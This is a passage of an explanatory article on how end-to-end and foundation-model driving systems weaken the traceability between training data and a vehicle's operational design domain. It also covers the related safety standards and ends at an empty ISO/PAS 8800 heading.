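# End-to-end and foundation-model driving systems, and the lost link between training data and operating domain

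## What is an operating domain, and how is training data tied to it?

An automated driving system is a combination of sensors, computers and software that drives a road vehicle in place of a person for all or part of a trip. Nearly all such systems rely on machine learning. Engineers feed a neural network many recorded examples and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match what they want, such as a box around every pedestrian. What the network can do on the road therefore depends heavily on what the recordings contained. A network trained only on recordings of dry roads may do badly in snow, and an inspector cannot find this out by reading the code, because the behaviour is determined by millions of weights rather than written rules.

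Safety engineers wrote down the conditions a vehicle was built for, called its operational design domain (ODD) or "operating domain" for short. They then linked the training data to this domain by showing that the data contained those conditions. Since about 2023, many developers have moved to single large networks that learn from enormous fleet recordings, computer-generated scenes and general internet data, which makes it hard to say which data support which conditions. How much is lost depends on how that link worked before and how much it ever proved.

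### The stated conditions

The term operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International, the engineering society behind the scale of driving automation levels from 0 to 5. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These include limits of weather, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One of its examples is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along one fixed route and only by day. Another is a vehicle that stays inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

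All the conditions of an operating domain have to hold at once, so a vehicle built for freeways in fair weather is outside its domain on a freeway in a storm. The domain also reflects the manufacturer's intentions. SAE International notes that a limit may be based on business considerations, such as expected revenue, as well as on what the technology can manage.

How much the domain statement matters depends on who is driving. At Levels 1 and 2 (adaptive cruise control, or combined steering and speed control), a human driver must watch the road and the feature, correct its mistakes and do the rest of the driving. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures and exits from the domain, for example by pulling over, and the person on board may be asleep. Level 5 would be the same with no domain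 limits. If a supervised car meets a condition that its developer never prepared for, the driver is supposed to catch the error. A driverless car has no one to do this, so its developer needs evidence that the system can handle every listed condition before the car goes on the road.

J3016 deliberately gives little detail about which conditions to list. ISO 34503, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023), supplies that detail in a standard vocabulary with three main branches. Scenery covers what stays in place, such as road types, lanes, junctions and surfaces. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle itself. The vocabulary grew partly out of PAS 1883, a 2020 specification from the British Standards Institution (BSI). The current edition, *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025),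 is now a guide to applying the international standard. Researchers often use a different scheme, the six-layer model from the PEGASUS project, which separates road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information.

ISO also distinguishes the operating domain from the *target operational domain*, the real conditions in the place where the vehicle will run. ISO acknowledges that in practice no written domain will list all of these conditions, so it asks for an objective boundary and for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle crosses it.

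### Scenarios, coverage and the safety case

A domain describes standing conditions, such as a wet urban street at night. A scenario adds events, such as a cyclist swerving round a parked van on that street while the car approaches. Engineers write scenarios at several levels of detail. A *logical* scenario leaves some quantities open (the cyclist rides at between 10 and 25 km/h), and a *concrete* one fixes each quantity so that a test team can run it.

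An operating domain lists the conditions in which a system may operate, but not what it must demonstrably do in them. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), of the trucking company Torc, make this criticism in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*. They propose combining the conditions with a catalogue of 21 behaviours, so that "lane change" and "rain" become a testable case, such as a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second target gap.

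Coverage is the extent to which a collection of situations includes the conditions of the domain. The term can refer to test coverage, for the situations in which engineers checked the system, or training coverage, for those from which the network could learn. ISO 34503 requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the domain, which is test coverage. Developers can use the same list of conditions to assess training coverage, but this requires a separate comparison.

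Both kinds of coverage contribute to the safety case. *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (Weissensteiner and Stettinger, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, for the absence of unreasonable risk. For an automated vehicle, the top-level claim is that it behaves safely in the target domain. The narrower claims beneath it are that hardware and software faults are under control, that attackers cannot take over, and that the system performs well enough when nothing is broken. Developers do not claim zero risk or safety everywhere. According to *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, the domain limits what the developer has to argue and verify, but the developer has to ensure that the vehicle does not leave it.

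### From hazard to recording

In the classical method, engineers begin this argument with hazards and bring in training data at the end. They list the ways the system could hurt someone and the conditions that make each one worse. For example, seeing a pedestrian too late is a hazard, and darkness and rain aggravate it. They then decide which conditions to accept and which to exclude, and record the result as the operating domain.

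Each condition then has to become an attribute with definite values, because neither a person nor a program can check for "bad weather". In a well-documented case from aviation, *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) took a camera system that finds the runway during a landing. They first defined ranges for six numbers describing the aircraft's position and tilt, including a distance to the aiming point of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, a sideways angle of at most 4 degrees, and a roll of at most 10 degrees. Because the network receives pixels rather than angles, they then set about projecting the geometry of the landing onto the camera image to establish where a runway can appear, and they propose expressing weather through image properties such as brightness and contrast. Only then could they write data quality requirements, among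 them completeness (the data fill the ranges) and representativeness (the data follow the right distribution).

Cappi and colleagues also narrowed the domain to suit the detector. An object detector has no good way to choose between two parallel runways, so they restricted the domain to landings with a single candidate runway, fully visible. They note that such a restriction must be negotiated with the designers of the whole system. The European aviation regulator, EASA, attaches the operating domain to the learned component, whereas J3016 attaches it to the driving system or feature. Kaakai and Adibhatla (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, draw a similar contrast between their own approach, which starts from the categories of data that a component can encounter in operation, and that of self-driving car developers,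 who start from scenarios.

Once the attributes are fixed, the developer states how much data each combination of values needs. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) describes a data set specification in which every sample has descriptive attributes and the attributes together span the domain. The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021), a set of recommendations for building datasets, states that training and test datasets "must be traceable to this ODD", with each operational situation sufficiently represented. Traceability lets an engineer find the data that support any stated condition and the condition for which any piece of data was collected.

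The next step is to collect the data. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, planned recordings for city trucks and trams and rated each kind of condition by how easily a team can plan for it. Roads are easiest, because OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map, shows where to find cobbles, low bridges and tram crossings. Forecasts help somewhat with rain. Crews can't schedule the behaviour of other road users or most temporary roadworks, so they record these when they come across them.

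People or software then label the recordings, both for objects (this is a cyclist) and for conditions (this is heavy rain at dusk). The team compares these labels with the stated domain, a step called gap analysis. Kroth and colleagues compare the target domain with the "recorded ODD", which is everything the sensors captured, list what is missing, and send the vehicle out again until coverage is adequate. Finally, the team tests the trained network on recordings kept out of training, organised by the same attributes.

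Few teams followed the process that cleanly. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, one engineer described sorting camera data by the domain's descriptions to find what is missing and guide further collection. Another said that some of the data the domain requires is still very hard to get. Kroth and colleagues found that public datasets rarely record the exact environmental conditions and give a general indication at best, so outsiders can often only estimate the weather from a recording's time and place.

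### Rabe's formal version

Engineers have mostly linked training data to the operating domain using spreadsheets and their own judgment. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026), a plan for a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Ilmenau, proposes a mathematical form for this link. Rabe contrasts it with OpenODD, a description language from the automotive standards association ASAM, which he says supports measures of test coverage but does not deal with dataset coverage.

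Rabe treats the domain as a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines the vehicle itself, a set of "intruders" (his word for the other moving things) and an environment, such as a city street lit to at least 500 lux. A motion model describes everything that moves by the region it may occupy, the speeds it can reach and the paths it might follow. Logical constraints remove the many combinations that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway at right angles. A *support function* then links each remaining scenario to the recordings that show it.

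Rabe describes the quality properties in words. In symbols, write O for the set of scenarios and σ(s) for the data points that the support function assigns to scenario s. The properties then come to roughly this:

- **Completeness:** σ(s) is not empty for any s in O.
- **Sufficient support:** σ(s) holds at least n data points for every s in O.
- **Representative distribution:** the share of the data that falls in σ(s) is close to the share of s in the operating domain. Rabe asks only that the data represent the domain without bias, and this is the natural reading.

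The weakness is that Rabe gives no value for n and the formalism provides no way to derive one, because the number of examples a network needs depends on the network and the task.

Rabe builds a five-step workflow around the formalism. A team describes the domain in ordinary language, breaks the description into dimensions such as road type and weather, and writes the formal set of scenarios. It then analyses an existing dataset along those dimensions and adapts it, pruning what the domain does not need and adding what it lacks. According to the abstract, the method substantially reduces dataset size "while preserving performance". But the body of the plan lists trials to measure this, on the public driving datasets KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes, as next steps and reports no results from them. The plan clearly states what traceability would mean, but gives no evidence yet that it makes networks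 better or safer.

### An example with 180 cells

In this invented example, a driverless taxi's operating domain has four road types (motorway, rural road, urban main road, residential street), five kinds of weather (dry, light rain, heavy rain, fog, snow), three light levels (day, twilight, night) and three speed bands (below 30 km/h, 30 to 60, above 60). That makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 180 combinations, or cells. The taxi never exceeds 60 km/h on a residential street, which rules out 5 × 3 = 15 cells and leaves 165. The developer has 99,000 labelled clips of 20 seconds each (550 hours of driving), an average of 600 clips per cell.

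The hazard analysis has produced this requirement: the system must detect a pedestrian crossing an urban main road at night, in rain, at any speed up to 60 km/h. It touches one road type, two kinds of weather, one light level and two speed bands, hence four cells. The developer has decided that each needs at least 200 clips in which a pedestrian actually crosses. A query on the labels gives:

| Urban main road, night | All clips | Clips with a crossing pedestrian | Missing |
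|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain, below 30 km/h | 1,120 | 410 | 0 |
| Light rain, 30 to 60 km/h | 900 | 260 | 0 |
| Heavy rain, below 30 km/h | 480 | 230 | 0 |
| Heavy rain, 30 to 60 km/h | 310 | 35 | 165 |

The last row is a gap. The developer can find it only by tracing the requirement to a particular cell and the cell to particular clips, because it does not show in the average of 600 or the cell's total of 310. To fix it, the developer either sends cars to main roads with busy crossings on nights when heavy rain is forecast, or removes heavy rain at those speeds from the domain and makes the taxi slow down.

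The trace also works from the clip upwards. Suppose an engineer opens a clip from the third row and finds the camera fogged by condensation. The engineer can use the clip's labels to find its cell, then the requirement that cell serves and the hazard behind it. If 60 of the cell's 230 useful clips came from the same car in the same week, discarding them leaves 170, and the cell, which had passed, now fails. Without the trace, the developer would know that 60 clips were bad but not which requirement they supported.

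The example makes the method look easier than it is. If the developer adds four levels of traffic density and three kinds of road surface, the 180 cells become 2,160, and the same 99,000 clips average about 46 per cell. Cappi and colleagues ran into the same growth and recommend reducing the number of parameters by looking for dependencies among them. Speed bands can also hide gaps in the data. Every clip in the 30 to 60 band might have come from a car doing 32 km/h, while the braking distance at 60 is four times that at 30. Weissensteiner and Stettinger point out that dividing a continuous quantity into bins for testing introduces an error about where the vehicle passes and fails, and the same problem applies to training data. Rabe's properties can also conflict. If the dataset matches the distribution of real driving, a cell that accounts for 0.05 per cent of that driving gets about 50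 clips, which is below the minimum of 200.

### What a full grid proved

Even if the developer fills every cell, the safety case can show only that the data were there, not that the network learned from them. Training usually minimises an average error over the whole dataset, and 200 clips are about 0.2 per cent of 99,000, so a network could fail on every one of them and its average error would hardly change. If all the heavy-rain crossings came from one avenue, the network may have learned features of that avenue instead of how to handle crossings in heavy rain. The grid also contains only attributes that somebody thought to list, so if umbrellas are not listed, it will not show that every pedestrian in the rain carries one. Conversely, an empty cell does not prove that the network will fail there, since a network that handles fog by day and clear nights may cope with fog at night.

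The tie between training data and operating domain was therefore always indirect evidence of safe behaviour, and direct evidence had to come from testing. The bodies drafting certification rules still asked for the tie. Cappi and colleagues report that the coming aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, derives data quality requirements from the definition of the domain. There is good reason for this, since an assessor can audit a table of cells and clips without understanding the network, and before the vehicle has driven on public roads. Although a full cell proves little, the developer must respond to an empty one by collecting data, shrinking the domain or explaining why neither is needed.

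The link between training data and operating domain was most useful after a failure. If a car missed a pedestrian in heavy rain, a developer with a traceable dataset could check whether the data lacked such cases or the network had failed to learn from them. Recording more data fixes the first problem but may not help with the second, which calls for a different training method or model.

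## How do end-to-end and foundation-model driving systems break that tie?

In the taxi example, a hazard could be traced to individual clips because one part of the taxi's software detected pedestrians and had its own training data. Newer systems merge such parts or drop them. Following one camera frame through the older design and then through the newer ones shows the effect.

### One frame through separate modules

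Suppose the taxi is doing 50 km/h on an urban main road at night, in heavy rain, when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. In the classical design, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes, the frame passes through a chain of modules. Localisation finds the car's position on a detailed map. Perception detects the objects in the frame and outputs a short list, with an entry such as "pedestrian, 40 m ahead, moving left at 1.4 m/s". Prediction forecasts where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, planning picks a path that brakes in time, and control turns that path into brake pressure.

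Each module has its own evidence. The perception network learns from frames in which people have drawn boxes around pedestrians, so engineers can require it to detect a crossing pedestrian at 40 metres in heavy rain at night, then look for frames that show this. The prediction network learns from recorded pedestrian tracks. The planner may be hand-written code, which needs tests instead of training data. If the taxi fails to brake, an engineer can read the list of objects that perception passed on and, if the pedestrian is missing, check perception's data.

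However, the list holds only what somebody decided to put on it. If it has no field for a glance over the shoulder, the planner never gets that information. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that developers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good planning. Engineers can also spend years writing rules for rare situations that a human driver handles without thinking.

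### The same frame through one network

An end-to-end system learns the whole mapping from sensor input to a planned path or controls. In 2016 NVIDIA showed a network that steered a car from camera images alone, but end-to-end systems reached large fleets only recently. In 2024 Tesla released version 12 of Full Self-Driving, its driver-supervised system. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, who describe Tesla from outside, a single network replaced everything between the cameras and the controls, including thousands of lines of hand-written code. Tesla kept this design in versions 13 and 14, and the model grew about thirtyfold between versions 12 and 14.

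Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reported in December 2025 that Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, had explained the reason for the change. He said modular code had been much easier to debug, but human values had proved very hard to write down as rules. Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, also trains one network for the whole driving task and argues that it adapts more easily to new cities.

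*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a research model from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in enough detail to follow the frame through it. EMMA builds on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model for text and images. It receives images from all the cameras around the car, a route instruction such as "go straight", and the car's recent positions as text. It returns the car's next positions as pairs of coordinates, also in text. For the pedestrian in the rain, a good answer would be a row of points that get closer together and stop short of the crossing.

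EMMA can go from camera images to a planned path without explicitly identifying pedestrians. The basic version outputs the path directly, but EMMA can also first write a rationale that describes the scene, lists the important objects and their coordinates, and states a decision. Waymo never presented EMMA as ready for its cars. The model could not combine camera images with lidar (laser ranging) or radar, and it needed more computing power than conventional models.

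### Designs that keep readable parts

Understanding AI found Waymo's reputation as the rule-based opposite of Tesla wrong, or at least greatly exaggerated, after Waymo's December 2025 description of the software in its commercial fleet. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* presents a single foundation model with three main parts. A sensor-fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and produces a list of objects, plus *embeddings*, which are long rows of numbers whose meaning comes from training rather than from an engineer. A driving VLM, trained using Gemini, interprets the scene as a whole. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, and turning round is wiser even if the lane is clear. A world decoder uses the output of both to forecast what other road users will do and to produce a map and paths for the car.

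Waymo trains the model end to end, meaning that error signals from the decoder pass back through the other two parts during training. The pedestrian still appears as a readable object, and a separate layer checks the path before the car follows it.

General Motors calls its version "compound AI". Agarwal, who directs onboard autonomy at GM, described it in *Compound AI* (March 2026). One shared network processes the sensor data, and "perception decoders" translate its internal numbers into human-readable object tracks and maps. The path generator uses both the tracks and the untranslated numbers, and fixed guardrails such as physical limits then act on the path. Agarwal claims that this design extends to new domains and rare cases better than a modular system, needs less data than a pure end-to-end one, and is easier to inspect and validate than the latter, but he gives no measurements.

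NVIDIA, which sells chips and software to carmakers, has taken a third approach by adding written reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that writes a short explanation, for instance that it is slowing because a pedestrian is crossing, and then produces a path of 64 points over 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA announced the Alpamayo family in January 2026 with a model of 10 billion parameters (adjustable weights). On 4 August, it released the weights of *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), which has 34 billion parameters.

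All these systems count as end-to-end. Guan and colleagues call the term overloaded and argue that a system is end-to-end if its parts are trained together to improve the final driving behaviour, whether or not it has readable internal structure. That structure matters more for the operating domain, because some of these designs have internal parts to which a safety requirement can be applied and others do not.

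### No component for the requirement

In a pure end-to-end system, there is no separate component to which the developer can apply the requirement to detect a crossing pedestrian at 40 metres. The developer can restate it for the whole car, which must slow down and not hit the pedestrian, and can test that. But the restated requirement no longer corresponds to a particular dataset. Every clip that influenced how the network brakes matters, including clips of red lights, cyclists and stationary lorries as well as crossing pedestrians. The system may still produce some readable output, since Nebot and Berrio Perez mention interfaces that show the driver predicted 3D occupancy. Such a display helps a supervisor, but it does not prove that the network based its path on what the screen shows.

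Waymo and GM can attach the requirement to the object list again and test the list on its own. But the path generator also uses the embeddings, so the car might brake for a pedestrian who is missing from the list, or drive on towards one who is on it. A perfect score for the list would therefore cover less of the car's behaviour than in the modular design. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can simply list a set of variables that is enough for good driving. If he is right, nobody can write a complete specification for the interface either.

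Joint training also makes it harder to tell which data support which part of the system. Hwang and colleagues trained EMMA on path planning, object detection and road layout together, and the combined model matched or beat versions trained on one task alone. Recordings without labelled objects had apparently improved object detection. The training procedure draws examples in proportion to dataset size. Waymo's internal sets held about 24.4 million planning examples, 11.8 million for detection and 8.3 million for road layout, so in a mixture of all three at full size only about a quarter of the examples would carry object labels. The data that support pedestrian detection then can't be narrowed to less than the whole training set.

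### Labels that record a path

The planning set shows the second break. It contains 203,117 hours of driving in 30-second scenarios, and Waymo took one frame from each. Spread over the 165 cells of the taxi's grid, that would be nearly 150,000 frames per cell, compared with the 600 clips the invented developer had. But training needs only one label, where the car went next, and the car's log supplies it without human work. For the frame with the pedestrian, the label is a series of positions that show the car slowing to a stop. A red light would produce much the same label. An engineer can search data labeled this way for hard braking, but not for pedestrians or rain.

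Developers also have little reason to add the missing description. Hwang and colleagues tested which parts of EMMA's written rationale improved its planning. Naming the important objects improved planning by 1.5 per cent, and stating a driving decision improved it by 3.0 per cent. Describing the scene (the weather, the time of day, the type of road) made no difference (0.0 per cent), but they kept the description because it makes the model easier to explain. A team that pays only for labels that improve driving would drop the scene descriptions, which link a frame to the operating domain.

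NVIDIA used two rules for labelling driving conditions. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that human annotators recorded weather, lighting and road conditions for part of the data used to adapt its VLM to driving, and it gives the operating domain as the reason. For its main set of reasoning examples, annotators note a condition only if it influenced the driver's decision, and the paper criticises older datasets for superficial causes such as "sunny weather". The second rule is sensible for teaching a model to reason, but if a driver in light rain behaved just as on a dry road, the label will not mention rain. A count of rain labels would therefore underestimate the number of rainy examples by an unknown amount.

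Software also chooses the clips. For the reasoning set, rules pick out moments such as yielding to a pedestrian or passing roadworks and balance the number of clips per manoeuvre, so the set may be even across manoeuvres but very uneven across weather. Car fleets make similar choices on board, before any data reaches the developer. People check or write roughly a tenth of the labels, and large general models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 write the rest. GPT-5 also grades them, and its grades agreed with human ones in 92 per cent of cases.

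Waymo has moved further from recordings of human driving. It once relied heavily on manual driving data, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. A model it calls the Critic flags poor driving in the driverless logs, and Waymo generates better paths, which no car has driven, to use as labels in its training data. It tests the updated software in simulation before putting it on the cars.

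### Learning from outside the recordings

Even a complete index of the driving data would leave out what the model learned elsewhere. EMMA gives a rough idea of how much that can be. Hwang and colleagues measured how far its planned path strayed from the real one over three seconds on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. The average error was 0.37 metres when training started from random weights and 0.32 when it started from Gemini's weights. Additional pretraining on 200,000 hours of Waymo's internal driving data reduced it to 0.29, a smaller gain than general pretraining gave. The evidence is thin, because the scenes were fairly simple, the differences are a few centimetres, and the model's plans did not affect what happened next. Still, some of the ability came from material that was not collected for driving.

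Alpamayo's backbone, a VLM called Cosmos-Reason, was trained on 3.7 million question-and-answer examples, of which 24,700, or about 0.7 per cent, were curated driving videos. NVIDIA then added more data on driving and on robotics, healthcare, retail and logistics, expecting a general understanding of the physical world to carry over. A warehouse video may well teach a model how boxes fall, but it doesn't belong anywhere in a grid of road types and weather. The earlier training data of the models underneath Cosmos-Reason is a larger problem, and outsiders can only partly determine what it contained.

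Reinforcement learning adds experience late in training. The developer lets the model drive in simulation and rewards or penalises the result. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe this as the usual second stage, after the model has learned to imitate human drivers and before it goes to the fleet. Waymo does this with its simulator and its Critic. *Alpamayo-R1* instead compares the model's planned paths with recorded ones. It also rewards explanations that another large model rates as good, and agreement between the explanation and the path.

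In a simulator the developer sets the rain and the darkness, so the conditions are easy to log. But the log is a weaker guide to what the model has learned than a log of recorded driving would be, because what the model learns from a rainy episode depends on the reward. If the Critic rarely penalises late braking on wet roads, a million wet episodes will not teach early braking. The episodes also depend on the model's own choices at that point in training. A version that always slows down early never encounters the situations that follow from slowing down late. A complete account of coverage would have to include the reward and the errors it fails to penalise.

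### Distillation

The model in the car is often not the model that learned from all this. The large versions are too slow and too expensive to run in a vehicle, so developers train a small *student* to imitate a large *teacher*. For a scene x, the developer runs the teacher and gets an output T(x), such as a path. The student produces its own output S(x), and training adjusts the student's weights to make the difference small across a whole collection of scenes, called the transfer set:

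minimise the sum, over all x in the transfer set, of the distance between S(x) and T(x).

The developer can add a term for the path a human actually drove, but the method doesn't need one.

Waymo adapts its foundation model into three teachers, one each for driving, simulation and criticism, and distils a student from each. NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher for compact models in cars. NVIDIA manager Matt Cragun said the in-vehicle version has about 2 billion parameters, a seventeenth of the original, according to *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special on a Nikkei industry summit in September.

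The deployed model's scenes and targets now have to be traced separately. The scenes in the transfer set are ordinary recordings or simulations, which a developer can sort by condition. The targets come from the teacher's weights, and so from everything that shaped the teacher. Suppose the transfer set contains the 200 clips of pedestrians crossing in heavy rain required for the taxi. That cell of the grid passes, but if the teacher brakes late in heavy rain, the clips train the student to brake late too. If the teacher handles fog well but the transfer set contains no fog, nobody knows how much of that skill the student kept. A grid for the student is therefore weak evidence of what it learned unless there is also a grid for the teacher.

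GM's plan also reverses the classical order, in which the operating domain came first and determined which data to collect. Agarwal wants GM to distil each product, from simple driver assistance to a driverless car, from one general system that contains every capability. GM sets the domain, the cost and the performance bar separately for each product. Most of the learning has already taken place when a product gets its domain, although the transfer set for that product could still be chosen to fit it.

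The teacher may also belong to another company. NVIDIA releases Alpamayo 2 Super under a licence that lets carmakers adapt it, distil it and sell the result. The model card lists roughly 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million reasoning examples, and gives the deployment geography as "Global". It does not break the hours down by weather, light or road type, so a carmaker building a motorway feature for fog cannot look up how much fog the model was trained on. NVIDIA tells users in the card to run additional tests with data from their own use case, which leaves them relying on test coverage rather than training coverage.

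### What HySAFE-AI changes in failure analysis

Safety engineers have two standard ways of finding how a machine can fail. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the parts, the ways each can fail and the consequences. They then rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it. In *HySAFE-AI*, Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025), all at NVIDIA, gave three reasons why these methods work badly for end-to-end driving models.

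Both methods assume that parts either work or fail, whereas a network spreads its information over many numbers, and its failures appear as statistical drift. Both also assume that an engineer can follow a chain from cause to effect, but a network's millions of interacting parameters provide no such chain. They assume stable behaviour over time as well, while a network's response to the same pedestrian may change with the preceding frames and the surroundings. In a fault tree, the whole driving model becomes a single box, and an analysis that stops at "the network failed" does not identify anything an engineer could fix.

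These are good reasons, but the second also applies to the detection network in a modular car, which nobody could interpret either. In the modular design, though, the uninterpretable part was smaller and had a stated job.

Pitale and colleagues keep both methods and look inside the box. As a precondition, they require access to the model's architecture. They built a reference design from two published models, GAIA-2 (from Wayve) and GenAD, and went through its internal blocks. They then matched the traditional FMEA keywords to failures typical of AI. "Incorrect value" becomes hallucination, for example, which on the road means a phantom pedestrian on a highway. Their table has eight rows, and two of them treat the training data as a part that can fail:

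| Failure | Severity × frequency × detection | Score | After the proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misjudges other road users' motion in bad weather | 9 × 7 × 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Training data are out of date (no e-scooters, for example) | 9 × 6 × 4 | 216 | 54 |
| Training data are corrupted (wrong labels, miscalibrated sensors) | 10 × 4 × 2 | 80 | 40 |

A pipeline that keeps adding difficult cases from the fleet remedies old data, and checks on labels and calibration remedy corrupted data. Other remedies work while the car is driving, such as a monitor for uncertain predictions and a rule-based check on the path, so that a single fault no longer causes an accident.

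Experts assigned all these numbers by judgment. The improvement comes entirely from lower detection scores, which no experiment supports. The table therefore shows where experts think the risks lie, but it isn't evidence that the remedies work.

In the bad-weather row, Pitale and colleagues give the cause as traffic scenes that differ from the training data, such as heavy snowstorms, and rate the frequency at 7. With a traceable dataset, an engineer could count the snowstorm clips and base the rating partly on that number. HySAFE-AI assigns the failure to a block in the architecture that relates successive frames to one another, but it provides no way to find the relevant clips from that block.

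### What complete records would restore

Some of the breaks would disappear if a developer had kept complete records, including every frame with its weather and light, the rules that selected it, every simulated episode, and the full history of the teacher. The others come from the design of these systems and would remain.

| Where the tie fails | Designs most affected | Would complete records repair it? |
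|---|---|---|
| The requirement has no component | Tesla, Wayve, basic EMMA; in part Waymo and GM | No |
| Labels give a path, without conditions | Tesla, Wayve, EMMA | Yes, if somebody adds the conditions separately |
| Pretraining on general data | EMMA, Waymo, Alpamayo | In part; much of that material has no driving condition to record |
| Software selects the data | All of them | Yes, if the log includes the rules and what they rejected |
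| Reinforcement learning in simulation | Waymo, Tesla | For the conditions, yes; for the effect of the reward, no |
| Distillation | Waymo, GM, cars built on Alpamayo | For the student's scenes, yes; for its targets, only as far as the teacher's own records go |

Much of the link is therefore lost because developers don't label their data. They could tag every clip with rain, darkness and road type and still train an end-to-end network on it. They skip this because training works without the tags, and only software could tag 24 million examples. The tags would restore the count of clips per condition. Like the classical grid, though, they would not show that the network learned from those clips.

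No archive makes failures as easy to repair as they were for the taxi's developer, who found 165 clips missing and could record them. In a training set of 24 million examples, 165 more would be about seven in a million, so training on randomly drawn examples would rarely include them. The developer would have to train on them far more often than their share of the data, or simulate the situation and reward the right response. Either step changes weights that the network also uses in every other condition, so an engineer who improves braking in heavy rain has to test the car again on dry roads.

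## What do the safety standards ask of training data?

A developer who cannot tell which clips support which conditions still has to satisfy assessors, who work from standards. The four most important documents for automated cars are UL 4600, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083. None of them is a law. A "shall" in a standard binds only a company that claims to follow the standard or has promised a customer that it will, although laws and type-approval rules can give standards more force by referring to them. The four documents differ widely in how much they require of training data, as distinct from the data for testing the finished system.

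### UL 4600

UL, the American safety organisation that began as Underwriters Laboratories, wrote UL 4600 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The third and current edition, from March 2023, added driverless trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard requires the developer to build a safety case. Each clause states a requirement and then lists "prompt elements", topics for the developer to consider so that they don't overlook anything important. Nat Beuse, who was head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and sat on the panel for the standard, said, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it" (Mobility Engineering, *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*).

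UL (2023) covers training data in one short item, which requires the developer to deal with the effects of data that may be inaccurate, incomplete or biased. The item applies equally to machine-learning training data, test data, field reports and other validation data. In each case, the developer must consider the problem and then argue that the risk is acceptable despite it. The standard does not address how much risk society should accept. Because the form of the evidence is open, a developer with a huge, poorly indexed training set can meet this requirement. How strict the requirement is in practice depends on the assessor who reads the argument.

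UL also requires developers to address everything they leave out of the operating domain. In one of its examples, the developer excludes snow. Snow may still fall during a trip that began in clear weather, so the developer argues in the safety case that the car can stop in its lane in snow and that such stops will be rare enough to be acceptable. If the network that plans the stop also does the rest of the driving, it probably needs to be trained on some examples of snow, which a training set designed strictly around the domain would not contain. Broad fleet data may work better here than the classical grid.

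UL 4600 does not cover how well a human supervises the car. Much of the safety argument for Tesla's driver-supervised system, one of the most prominent fleet-trained systems, is therefore outside the standard while the driver remains responsible.

### ISO 21448

The older standard, ISO 26262, covers harm caused by faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm caused by a system without such faults, a subject engineers call safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). A detector that misses a pedestrian in heavy rain has no fault in this sense, but it performs too poorly for the situation. The rain is the *triggering condition* that exposes this weakness.

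ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, which gives four areas. For the driverless taxi they might look like this:

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | A pedestrian crosses on a dry day and the taxi brakes in time | A pedestrian crosses on stilts; nobody thought of this, but the taxi would brake in time |
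| **Hazardous** | A pedestrian crosses in heavy rain and the taxi brakes late | A large umbrella hides a pedestrian's outline and the taxi would not brake; nobody has noticed |

The developer has to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous areas. Better training data can remedy a known hazard, but so can a better sensor, a lower speed or a narrower operating domain. The developer has to search for unknown hazards, on the road and in simulation, until it can argue that few enough remain.

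Because the four areas contain scenarios, the requirements apply to the car's behaviour and the tests that reveal it. They apply to training data only when an engineer traces a hazard back to the data. A fleet helps engineers find hazards, since each takeover by a supervising driver may point to one that nobody had listed. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, an SAE paper of April 2026, nevertheless describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for Levels 3 to 5, and presents UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 as the additions that close the gap.

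### ISO/PAS 8800

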